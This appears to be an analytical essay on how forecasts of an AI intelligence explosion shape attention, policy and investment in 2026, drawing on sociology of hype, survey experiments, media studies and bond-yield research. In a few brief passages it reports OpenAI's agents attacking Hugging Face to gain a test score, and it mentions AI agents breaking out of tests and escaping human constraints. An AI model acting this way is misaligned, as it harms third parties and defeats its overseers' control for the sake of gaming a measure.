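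These officials trusted the companies to handle the danger but did not believe what the companies' leaders said about its size. Amodei and Altman had plenty of access and attention, but their predictions on this question lacked authority. Trump and Johnson openly cited rivalry with China among their reasons. Saunders's account of those reasons does not mention the attack on Hugging Face. Spencer Cox, the Republican governor of Utah, also ruled out a moratorium but wanted Washington to do much more.

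On 14 September, Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. On 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. AI companies also agreed to an Accord on Super Intelligence with the White House. Altman said it committed the companies to developing safety standards, and Amodei wrote that it advocated steps similar to his proposal for resident evaluators. If Amodei's description is accurate, the accord is the best evidence from the United States that a proposal from the labs entered official policy, though in a voluntary form.

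The change had limits. In early November Trump said he didn't mind guardrails, provided they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. He has most consistently given competition with China as his reason. It is unclear from the public statements whether the labs, the incidents or the politics of an election year moved him from "hoax" to a task force. Amodei's second essay did not change the mood much. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described its reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

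Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill has not become law. In November, Casar made a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

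Sanders and Casar evidently take the prospect of superintelligence seriously, but they reject Amodei and Altman's preferred remedy, which is to let companies keep building under supervision. Their bill is much closer to the ban that MIRI and the Future of Life Institute want. Its terms come from the debate about an intelligence explosion, but this does not show that its sponsors relied on the labs' data, because campaigners had used the same terms for years.

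The AI bill that House leaders scheduled for a vote that September would require regulators to consider making large data centres pay the full cost of the power lines and substations built for them. A committee had approved it 52–0. Voters can see a rise in their household bills without having to trust anyone's forecast, and Saunders argues that opposition to AI entered politics through those bills while the national argument was about extinction.

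### An intelligence explosion in *Qiushi*

In November, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and raised the possibility that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

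The warning combines current behaviour with a forecast much like Good's. Chinese specialists had read the American companies' claims. A centre at Fudan University summarised Anthropic's June call for a coordinated slowdown and repeated its figure of a 52-fold speed-up in code. However, it paired that figure with the human working time that Anthropic had given for a 4-fold speed-up. The summary is not an official text and does not show where *Qiushi* got its account.

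Rivalry could also explain part of the essay, since a government that trails in AI would benefit if the leader slowed down. But during a Chinese state visit in September, Beijing and Washington had already taken a small practical step by setting up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Even a government that doesn't believe in an intelligence explosion could want a warning when the other's AI agents break out of a test.

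## What the cases share and how sociologists explain them

In all seven cases, someone predicted that AI would soon transform human affairs and asked others to act on that prediction. The cases differed in the reasons for believing the prediction and in how an outsider could find out if it was wrong.

| Who speaks | Ground of authority | Main audience | What they gained | What could show them wrong |
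|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil | A curve of computing power per dollar | Readers, entrepreneurs, executives | Course fees, a post at Google | AI below human level after 2029 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom | An argument about what superintelligence would do | Donors, technologists, later governments | Grants, a place on the agenda of governments | Far stronger AI that stays safe without their methods |
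| OpenAI's founders | A mission to build AGI for everyone | Researchers, investors, Microsoft | Staff, about $13 billion from Microsoft | Little, since nobody agreed on a test for AGI |
| Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as essayists | Their position at the head of a frontier lab | The public and officials | Attention, with no measured effect on readers | No superintelligence by the late 2030s, slow medical progress |
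| Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the authors of *AI 2027* | Detailed forecasts and time spent inside OpenAI | Investors, officials | A fund that reached $45 billion, testimony to the Senate | Missed dates for each step |
| Anthropic | Private data, partly examined by METR | Investors, policymakers | A share of the credit for an $81.3 billion share sale | Slower progress in later models, or release of the redacted evidence |
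| Lab heads and staff who ask for a slowdown | Proximity to the systems | Governments, rival companies | A voluntary accord, no binding law | AI research that does not speed up |

Over time the evidence has moved out of public view. Kurzweil published his milestones and his graph of 49 machines, so Theodore Modis could criticize the milestone lists in detail without anyone's permission. Bostrom's readers could test his logic. But Altman and Amodei wrote about a future they had partly seen in unreleased models, and by November 2026 the best evidence on the speed of AI research was in a METR report from which Anthropic had removed most of what METR found most informative. Few outsiders can afford to replace the missing evidence by repeating a training run that costs $100 million or more. *AI 2027* is the main exception because it came with public code, which let a critic find a serious weakness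 in it within about two months.

The speakers also differ in whether they build advanced AI or want its development stopped. Amodei and Yudkowsky both expect AI to take over AI research and think the result could be catastrophic, but they disagree about whether a careful developer can keep control and whether a halt is possible. The builders have raised far more money. Anthropic's share sale raised over 5,000 times as much as MIRI had received from its largest funder by 2022, mostly because Anthropic, unlike MIRI, has a product to sell.

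### How a promise becomes a requirement

Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, studied a research project at the Dutch chemical company AKZO, the growth of membrane technology and the international race to develop high-definition television. Van Lente's central claim is that promises turn into requirements. Somebody makes a general promise that attracts interest. Funders and colleagues translate it into specific targets and judge the work against them, and the promoters adjust the promise in light of the results. By then, a firm or government that ignores the technology has to explain why. Joly and Le Renard (2021) similarly write that promises help a new technology appear "as a necessity".

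OpenAI's history fits this account closely. The founders promised to develop AI for everyone's benefit, Ilya Sutskever worked out the hardware budget this would require, and the Charter then committed the company to staying at the cutting edge. To do so, OpenAI needed investors, who required returns. Both OpenAI and Anthropic now have hundreds of billions of dollars of computing to pay for.

But OpenAI also made promises of restraint, and most of these did not become lasting requirements. It dropped the cap on investors' returns, gave up the AGI clause in the Microsoft contract and left its offer to assist a rival out of its 2026 principles. The nonprofit did keep control of the business, after two attorneys general intervened. The cycle explains why spending commitments grow, but whether a promise binds a company seems to depend on who can enforce it. A supplier can sue over an unpaid bill,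 for example, but humanity has no such way to enforce the charter.

The cycle fits Kurzweil less well. His date of 2045 did not depend on anyone meeting a target, and no funder withdrew when his forecasts for 2019 mostly failed. The existence of a cycle also does not show whether the promise is sound. High-definition television, for example, did arrive, though not in the analogue form that Japan and Europe had raced to develop.

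### Deep hype and the dated claims of 2026

With ordinary hype, investors are pressed to buy before the opportunity closes, and disappointment follows soon if the product fails. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues that AGI is a case of a different kind, called deep hype. It promises to transform civilisation in an undefined future. Because such promises are "nearly impossible to verify in the present", money and attention can keep flowing for decades.

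Belsunces Gonçalves lists nine uncertainties that leave the promise of AGI open-ended. Four concern the technology: what AGI is, what people would use it for, when it will arrive and how it would make money. The other five concern its consequences for government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics. People fill these gaps with what the paper calls sociotechnical fictions, imagined technologies that audiences do not recognise as fiction because they borrow credibility from science. Vagueness helps the promise survive because promoters of AGI can always name another use, while promoters of a product with one purpose, such as insulin, cannot easily recover if it fails.

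This describes several of the cases well. OpenAI's Charter never defined "most economically valuable work", and Altman's "few thousand days" covers most of a decade. In April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion, then the largest funding round by a private technology start-up, while researchers still disagreed about the definition of AGI.

The theory is weaker on dates. Belsunces Gonçalves treats the spread of forecasts as a way of avoiding accountability. The examples include Shane Legg of DeepMind's 2011 estimate of a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, Amodei's remark that it could come as early as 2026, and Demis Hassabis's 2025 statement that it would begin to happen in 2030. These forecasts come from three people and can each be checked separately, even if together they look like one promise that keeps moving.

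In 2026 the claims also became easier to measure. *AI 2027* graded its own predictions, Anthropic's safety policy set a numerical threshold for faster progress, and METR estimated how much Anthropic had sped up. AI systems also helped to prove famous conjectures, including the Riemann hypothesis in November. A computer can check these proofs line by line, so people can accept them without trusting an AI company.

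Belsunces Gonçalves wrote that AGI is "not technically feasible" and that it did not grow out of scientific progress. Other researchers were already disputing the first claim in 2025, and the second is now very hard to defend. The mathematical proofs produced by AI show that the systems behind the promise of AGI have achieved a good deal. They do not show that an intelligence explosion is coming, since mathematics is unusually easy to check and much of AI research is not.

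Part of the theory still holds in another form. Anthropic's own threshold is a number and the data exist, but outsiders still cannot tell whether the company has crossed it, now because the data are secret. Secrecy has much the same effect as vagueness but is simpler to remedy, because a legislature can order a company to hand over existing data, while evidence about 2045 does not exist yet.

### The story as an ideology of corporate rule

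*Whose Singularity?* (Davis, 2021) offers a more political explanation. Davis defines the Singularity as a complete merger of human minds with technology and traces the pursuit of it to rich executives' wish to live forever. A corporation already outlives its members because the law treats it as a separate person. Davis argues that executives hope to keep their wealth and power permanently by merging with AI. The result would be corporate sovereignty, in which the business corporation has the highest authority over social life. Davis's evidence includes Peter Thiel's support for artificial islands outside any country's territory and Google co-founder Larry Page's funding of research on privately owned city-states.

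The wish for immortality fits Kurzweil's case, but the others can be explained largely without it. OpenAI's founders wrote to one another about Google, money and control, and Anthropic's investors could judge the company by its revenue.

Davis treats sovereignty as a matter of who makes the final decision, which gives a fair test of the larger claim. The state made the final decision when the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to withdraw two models, and when the attorneys general kept OpenAI's business under its nonprofit. But in September 2026, American officials left the question of a slowdown mostly to the companies. Davis is right that companies make decisions of public importance, but so far they do so because governments have chosen not to use their powers.

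Davis also compares the forecasters to Harold Camping, an American preacher who announced that the world would end on 21 May 2011 and, when it didn't, moved the date to October. The comparison is unfair to Kurzweil, Davis's main example, who has kept to 2029 since 1999 and to 2045 since 2005. *AI 2027* has changed its dates often, but in both directions and with published reasons.

O'Sullivan explains the prophecy of superintelligence without a theory about immortality. He calls it "a strategy for power" and argues that its promoters manufacture a sense of inevitability. They put human-level AI five to twenty years away, which is close enough to justify huge investments but too distant for their prediction to be tested soon. The threat of extinction makes public debate seem like a luxury. A machine that doesn't exist also gets more attention than the warehouse workers whose movements software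 already controls and the people who screen violent material for AI companies.

The moving window describes the decades after 1960 well, when one forecast after another expired, but it doesn't fit recent years. Legg chose 2028 when it was seventeen years away, and a window that stayed seventeen years ahead would now have reached 2043. Instead, *AI 2027* said in November 2026 that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. If that forecast is wrong, the error will have to be explained very soon.

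The ideology account is best at explaining proposed remedies. The heads of frontier labs usually conclude that responsible companies should keep building under supervision, which also suits their businesses. But MIRI uses the same story to demand a halt, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar use it to propose a ban, and the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal has used it to warn about frontier models in general. Corporate interest explains which version of the story a company prefers, but not why the company's opponents believe the story too.

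The theory may also fit any evidence. Belsunces Gonçalves treats Altman's warnings to the Senate and the investor Marc Andreessen's opposition to regulation as parts of the same programme. If asking for rules and resisting them both count as seeking power, no statement by a company could be evidence against the theory. A better test would examine how much each proposed rule would burden the company that supports it.

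### The story as a response to evidence

Many people in these cases would give a simpler explanation, which is that researchers who work closely with AI noticed that it was improving fast and drew the obvious conclusion. A good deal of evidence supports this. Yoshua Bengio played down the danger for years before changing his mind in 2023. The AI experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament underestimated how fast AI would improve. And *AI 2027* postponed its dates after 2025 when progress seemed slow, although a nearer date attracts more attention.

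Evidence cannot explain where the belief in an intelligence explosion came from, though. No machine came close to automating research when I. J. Good published his argument in 1965, or when Yudkowsky planned a self-improving AI in 2000. Evidence also explains only part of the agreement among believers today. Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues found that recruitment and research in AI safety reinforce each other. If people join a field because they read the same book, their agreement is much weaker evidence for a view than agreement among people who reached it separately.

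The evidence also supports only part of the belief. METR measured faster progress on well-specified tasks, but many of the people who cite this finding also expect superintelligence, and some expect extinction. Those expectations depend on further claims about research without clear goals and about how AI systems behave once people can no longer correct them.

These explanations are more compatible than their proponents suggest, because they are strongest for different periods. A small community kept the idea alive before there was much evidence for it. Vague promises helped raise the early money, which created obligations that made larger promises necessary. Since about 2023, the performance of the systems has probably done more than any rhetoric to spread the belief, while commercial interest has influenced what companies say should be done about it.

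### Explaining a belief and judging whether it is true

David Bloor, a founder of the sociology of scientific knowledge at Edinburgh, argued in 1976 that sociologists should explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of cause, a rule known as the symmetry principle. According to *A Tension in the Strong Program* (Shahryari, 2021), Bloor was objecting to historians who explained true beliefs by the evidence for them and false ones by politics, religion or money. Critics took him to mean that all beliefs are equally valid. In *Interview with David Bloor* (Briatte, 2007), he rejected this and said he was asking for "equal curiosity" about true and false beliefs.

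The symmetry principle applies to Sutskever's messages of July 2017. While making a case for raising far more money, he was right that progress would depend on enormous computing power and wrong that robotics would soon be solved. He had both expertise and an interest in funding when he made each forecast, so a historian following the principle would look for the influence of both on each one, rather than attribute the correct forecast to his insight and the wrong one to his interest in funding.

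The same messages show why it is a mistake to judge a claim true or false by its source, an error known as the genetic fallacy. A reader in 2017 who dismissed everything Sutskever wrote because it helped him raise money would have been right about robotics by luck and wrong about the most important trend in AI.

Shahryari finds a tension in Bloor's position, because Bloor also argues that reasons are social, since a scientific community decides what counts as evidence. If so, a historian who explains true beliefs by reasons and false ones by politics gives a social cause in both cases, and Bloor cannot call the treatment unequal. The practical advice still holds despite this objection. Anyone who asks what Anthropic gains from its forecasts should also ask what evidence it has, and should ask the same questions of its critics.

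The speaker's interest does matter when listeners have to take a statement on trust. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that AI progress has doubled and that it has not. A company that profits from the claim might make it 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false. An evaluator with nothing to gain might make it 90% and 10% of the time. After hearing the claim, the reader should believe it with probability

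company: 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%

evaluator: 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 90%

The company's interest doesn't make the claim false. It makes the statement less informative, because the company might have said the same thing anyway.

By this standard, Anthropic's unaudited figures of June 2026 deserve skepticism, as do Aschenbrenner's revenue forecasts for AI labs while his fund owns part of one, and MIRI's warnings when it asks for donations. The factual statements in Anthropic's S-1 deserve less skepticism, because investors can sue over false ones. This skepticism is unnecessary when a company admits something that damages it, as OpenAI did when it revealed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, or when a proof has been checked by computer, whoever paid for it.

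### The same test for the critics

Critics also gain standing from their stories. Audétat (2022), in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, asks why pessimistic stories about AI have done so well in the media. Critics who warn of corporate rule compete for the same attention as people who warn of extinction. Belsunces Gonçalves introduced the term "deep hype" as a contribution to the new field of hype studies, which held its first conference in September 2025 at Belsunces Gonçalves's own university. Researchers in that field have an interest in finding hype. The sums involved are tiny compared with Anthropic's, and, as with Sutskever, having an interest in a claim does not refute it.

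Their claims still need checking. Belsunces Gonçalves writes that an open letter calling for a pause in AI training appeared six days after a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, but the letter came out on 22 March, almost two months before the hearing. The paper also places Geoffrey Hinton among cyberlibertarians, defined as people who reject democratic regulation of technology. Hinton, however, signed the 2025 statement that calls for a ban on superintelligence.

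*Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025) rightly points out that talk of aligning AI with human values often assumes that people agree on those values. Bostrom argues that a program might seek control as a means to whatever goal it already has. Grba objects that a program with a fixed goal would have no reason to adopt domination as its ultimate purpose, but Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on that. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for the sake of a test score, which required no wish to dominate anybody. Grba also suggests that a taste for science fiction may be a sign of emotional immaturity among engineers, but even if that were true, it would have no bearing on whether their forecasts are correct.

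Critics also differ in how readily events could prove them wrong. O'Sullivan writes that his proposals for democratic control do not depend on whether superintelligence arrives. This is a reasonable position on who should govern AI, but it doesn't help officials decide how urgently to prepare. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor took a greater risk of being wrong by predicting that AI would take decades to change society even if the models improved quickly. Their prediction can be checked against hospitals' and employers' records.

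## Evidence that the story changes attention, policy and investment

The sociological explanations assume that predictions of an intelligence explosion change what people do. A promise can become a requirement, as van Lente described, only if funders and governments act on it. Researchers have tested parts of this assumption with survey experiments, studies of what newspapers and politicians talk about, and bond prices. They have learned a good deal about who believes the story, but much less about what it has caused.

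### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

In June 2023 the editors of Nature told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a demand that *Big bang, low bar* singles out for criticism. The reasoning is that attention is limited, so headlines about extinction leave less of it for biased software, fraud and lost jobs. According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), critics who argue this have to show both that talk of extinction causes certain effects, such as more hype or more prominence for technology executives, and that those effects reduce the effort to address present harms.

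*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, run in 2024 with 10,800 people in total, that tested whether such headlines change public opinion. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance so that they could not choose them to fit the results. One group saw five headlines with short introductions about catastrophe, a second saw five about immediate harms, a third saw five about benefits, and a control group saw none. To keep the tone the same, Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

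The catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which people rated as more likely than catastrophe.

One result does suggest that catastrophe headlines distract people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, with 3,000 people in the United States and Britain, the headlines lowered the rated impact of those harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After a correction for testing many hypotheses, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. In the third experiment, with 4,800 Americans, the rating rose by 0.11 points, which could easily be due to chance. The third experiment deserves more weight because it was larger and its participants rated every statement instead of one from each category. Together,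 the experiments make a large distraction effect on public opinion unlikely, but they don't rule out a small one.

*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* treats this study as proof that the distraction claim is false. That goes too far, because the study tested public opinion, not the priorities of officials or funders. People can rate two dangers as serious without giving anything up. But if a committee has time for ten hearings and holds two on superintelligence, it has only eight left for other subjects, even if its members worry about bias as much as before. Participants also read the headlines only once, after a year of real news about extinction, so the experiments cannot measure the effect of long exposure. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also leaves the effect on institutions open. It cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues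 that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

There is little evidence about funders, but some of it counts against the claim. In August 2023, after months of headlines about extinction, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, $1.33 million over three years. The foundation's 2021 grant to the group was $570,000 over five years. The new grant might have been even larger without the headlines, but there is no way to observe that.

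Experts do not seem to have focused on a single danger either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose, from a list of 24 risks, the three that concerned them most for 2025–2030. They most often chose weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). If the experts had chosen at random, each risk would have received about 12.5%.

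Extinction may be a poor subject for mobilising the public. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that jobs, relationships and mental health worked better than extinction. They work for campaign and policy organisations, which need to know what persuades people, but people who express concern in a survey may not join a campaign.

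### What newspapers and legislators talk about

Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, searched 387,051 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 for those that contained both an AI term and a risk term. The share of such articles rose from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025, with the sharpest increase after 2022. Shen then used software to find recurring topics and matched them to seven categories of risk. Four categories had enough coverage to track daily: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and social and environmental harm. The category for failures of AI systems themselves, including severe ones, lacked enough coverage because no distinct topic matched it, though the Journal may still have published articles about such failures.

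*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) found a similar pattern in 31,252 articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Social and environmental risks led the coverage overall. Left-leaning American outlets wrote most about these risks, and right-leaning ones wrote most about malicious use. The researchers used a language model to identify and classify the harms, and could collect only the free articles, about 17.5% of those they had found. Both studies suggest that present harms remained prominent in the news while talk of extinction grew, though neither can show how much coverage those harms would have had without that talk.

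*What Washington Says About AGI*, a LessWrong post from January 2026, found that only about 20 members of the United States Congress, or 4%, seemed to take AGI seriously. They came from both parties. The post used one AI model to search for every member's public statements on AI and another to score them. The search found nothing substantial for 151 members.

Even that count is generous. It includes Representative Eric Burlison because he said AI will probably be among the century's most consequential technologies, which many people who doubt AGI would accept. The post names 21 members and describes seven of them as mainly concerned about losing a race with China, so members who share a forecast can want opposite policies. The writer checked the quotations but only some of the scores, and calls the scores noisy.

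Some legislators say that a warning affected them. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes Representative Dusty Johnson telling a witness that the day's testimony had probably "scared the hell out of" many committee members. Legislators still discuss other subjects in such meetings. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Min's office, reports that members of a House subcommittee talked about destruction at a roundtable in April 2026, but also about AI-generated pornography and federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots. Draft laws also address present harms. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) begins its list of active bills with civil liberties and consumer protection.

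In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) coded fifteen hours of testimony from six Senate hearings with 21 witnesses in 2023 and 2024. Leach argues that senators adopted three ideas from industry: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and American companies should lead it.

One of Leach's examples supports this well. At the first hearing, Sam Altman said he hoped future AI would help cure cancer but warned that current systems could not. At the second, Senator Richard Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" and left out the warning. Leach also presents Senator Cory Booker as repeating an Nvidia executive's claim that the genie is out of the bottle, but this example fails because Booker said it at the first hearing and the executive at the third. Both men may have used a common phrase. To show influence, Leach would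 need to know what the senators thought before the witnesses spoke.

Like Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who both testified, Blumenthal also thought that superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away. Bengio and Russell had signed a letter asking for a pause, but Blumenthal dismissed such calls because he did not expect a pause to happen.

In Britain, the influence of one campaign group, ControlAI, is easier to trace. The House of Lords took up superintelligence four times between 8 January and 3 February 2026. In the first debate, Lord Fairfax called its arrival "the most pressing issue facing humanity", according to a transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes parliamentary records. Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) records a question from Lord Hunt on 26 January. Three days later, he opened a debate on an international moratorium by thanking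 ControlAI for its support, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament. ControlAI also drafted a bill on superintelligence that a Labour member introduced in the Commons, though such bills very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*.

This is good evidence that a small organisation can put the subject on a legislature's agenda, but it does not show that policy changed. On 3 February Lord Leong, speaking for the government, told the Lords that some experts expected AI to exceed human abilities by 2030, and pointed to the work of Britain's existing AI Security Institute (Parallel Parliament).

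### Do rival pictures of AI narrow the options?

A story can also influence policy by making some choices seem impossible. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) looks for this effect in three documents, each chosen to represent a different group: MIRI's *The Problem* for people who fear extinction, Marc Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* for people who want faster progress, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Timnit Gebru founded, for critics of present harms.

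They put four sets of questions to each text:

- What will society look like, and is AI a threat or a solution?
- Which groups win and lose, and which values matter most?
- Does AI continue earlier technical progress or break with it?
- Is the future already settled, or can people change it?

Oldenburg and Papyshev found that MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR each treat the future as fixed unless people adopt their remedy. MIRI expects extinction without a global halt, Andreessen expects stagnation without free markets, and DAIR expects AI to deepen inequality unless communities take control of it. The researchers conclude that these views make moderate, adjustable policies harder to consider. They also see similar assumptions in laws and strategies. President Biden's 2023 executive order, for example, set a threshold of 10^26 training operations, which treats computing power as a measure of danger.

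The comparison is useful because it applies the same questions to campaigners and critics. But calling it fatalistic to predict that disaster will follow unless governments act treats a conditional prediction as an unconditional one. MIRI campaigns for a treaty because it thinks a treaty could work. Manifestos are also exaggerated by design, so three of them cannot show what compromises the wider movements would accept.

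The evidence that these ideas narrow the options officials consider is weaker still. Oldenburg and Papyshev do not compare those options before and after officials encountered the ideas, and they acknowledge that they cannot explain how the ideas reach policymakers. Some of their examples suggest variety. They describe the European Union's AI Act as focused on present harms and Britain's institute as concerned with both present harms and catastrophe. They cite an analysis of 302 responses to the draft AI Act that found several conflicting views about what the law should do. A stronger test would count the distinct proposals in committee papers over several years and check whether the number fell as one narrative became dominant.

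### What interest rates would show

Investors can profit from predicting the future correctly, so economists have looked for beliefs about AI in market prices. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that the best place to look is the long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rate. People have little reason to save if they expect to be much richer later, and even less if they expect to die before they can spend the money, so in both cases borrowers must offer higher interest rates to attract savings.

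A standard formula, the Ramsey rule, makes this precise. With a term added for extinction, it is approximately

r = ρ + m + γg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, m is the yearly chance of extinction, g is growth and γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. With ρ = 1%, γ = 1, growth of 2% and no risk of extinction, r is 3%. Chow and colleagues define explosive growth as more than 30% a year, which would raise r to over 31%. A 5% yearly chance of extinction, with growth still at 2%, would raise r to 8%.

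Share prices are harder to interpret. Explosive growth would increase company profits but also the interest rate at which investors discount them, and extinction would make shares worthless. AI shares could therefore boom without anyone expecting an intelligence explosion, and if investors did expect one, some share prices might even fall.

Chow and colleagues first set out the argument in a January 2023 blog post. They observed that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low and concluded that either transformative AI was decades away or markets were badly mistaken. Their later paper supports the link between growth and interest rates with data on inflation-linked bonds from four countries and survey data from 89.

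The signal is weak, however, if investors think an explosion is possible but unlikely. A bond pays a fixed sum, which would be worth almost nothing to people who were extremely rich or extinct. If the bond pays in h years and the chance of either outcome before then is q, the bond loses a fraction q of its value, and its yearly yield rises by about (1 − q)^(−1/h) − 1.

| Chance before the bond pays | Rise in 10-year yield | Rise in 30-year yield |
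|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 50% | 7.2 points | 2.3 points |

Low rates are therefore strong evidence that investors don't confidently expect an intelligence explosion within ten years, but weak evidence that they don't give it a 10% chance within thirty.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Growth may bring goods that nobody can buy today, such as cures for ageing, in which case money could be more useful later and people might save more. By contrast, Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) presents a model in which households value wealth partly for the strategic advantage it will bring once advanced AI arrives. In this model, belief alone pushes interest rates up well before any breakthrough. A story could therefore affect the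 economy even if the technology never came, although so far this has been shown only in a model. The Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (March 2026) was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not appeared in interest rates.

### How bond yields moved when new models came out

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied changes in yields instead of their level. In their July 2026 revision, they examined American government bonds around 30 dates on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model, from November 2022 to December 2025. If a release made investors expect explosive growth or extinction sooner, yields should have risen. They fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Such a fall raises the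 price of a 20-year bond by roughly 2%. (MIT Sloan reversed the result in a summary of the first version, which said that bond prices had fallen.)

Andrews and Farboodi then divided the releases by whether the median Metaculus forecast for general AI moved earlier or later in the surrounding weeks. Yields fell significantly only around the 17 releases where the forecast moved earlier. To test whether this was chance, they repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. They also compared the releases with dates such as Federal Reserve meetings and inflation reports, and left out up to three releases at a time. The result held in most of these checks, but leaving out certain sets of two or three releases made it statistically insignificant. When they shifted the bond data in time instead of the release dates, the result held for a window of 15 trading days on either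 side of each release but not for 30.

The fall in yields is hard to explain. In the simplest economic model, it would mean that the average release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. It would be strange if good news about AI did either. Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations. The gains from AI might go to wealthy people who save much of their income and buy safe bonds. Faster growth might also improve the government's finances and make its debt safer, an idea they credit to Howard Kung and colleagues. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, which Kung co-wrote, calls the falling yields a puzzle and questions whether they must mean lower growth expectations.

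The same finding has supported opposite conclusions. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered "No" to the question in its title. Andrews and Farboodi now conclude that investors may take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, because news about AI moves assets not directly connected to it. Their evidence supports this modest conclusion better than any claim about how much growth investors expect. Even so, Nvidia's shares and the main American share index moved little more around the releases than around random dates.

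Björkegren (2025) extended the method in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*. Yields fell around releases of closed models, which only the developer can run or license, but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download. Investors may therefore care about who will profit from AI as well as how soon it will improve.

Shen's study of newspaper coverage also examined share prices. Shares that tended to rise with unexpected increases in misinformation coverage returned about half a percentage point a month more than shares at the other extreme, after adjustment for other known risks. The largest peaks in that coverage came from news about AI laws and safety commitments, and Shen suggests that investors were responding to clearer policy. The study had no category for severe AI failures, so Shen could not test whether investors respond to warnings about them.

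### Separating the story from the technology

These market studies measure how investors respond to new models and news. They do not isolate the effect of the intelligence explosion story, because better AI can increase both talk about it and investment. Suppose talk has no effect on investment, and companies invest $20 billion for every unit by which AI improves in a quarter. Newspapers publish more about an intelligence explosion when AI improves, but their coverage also varies for other reasons.

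| Quarter | Improvement in AI | Articles | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 unit | 100 | $20 billion |
| 2 | 1 unit | 200 | $20 billion |
| 3 | 3 units | 300 | $60 billion |
| 4 | 3 units | 400 | $60 billion |

AI improved by the same amount in the first and second quarters, and 100 extra articles brought no extra investment. The same is true of the third and fourth. Across all four quarters, however, the correlation between articles and investment is 0.89, and a straight line through the four points would suggest that every 100 extra articles bring $16 billion.

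ChatGPT's release shows why it can be hard to tell whether the story attracts investment. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* suggests that the release attracted investment, which then led to more worry about extinction. Someone who saw only the worry and the money could easily conclude that the worry had attracted the money. Aschenbrenner's fund and Anthropic's share sale are hard to interpret for a similar reason, since both offered investors a share in real technical progress as well as a story about where it would lead.

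In the table, comparing quarters with equal progress solves the problem. But in practice, investors and people who write about AI act on their expectations of future progress, which no index measures well.

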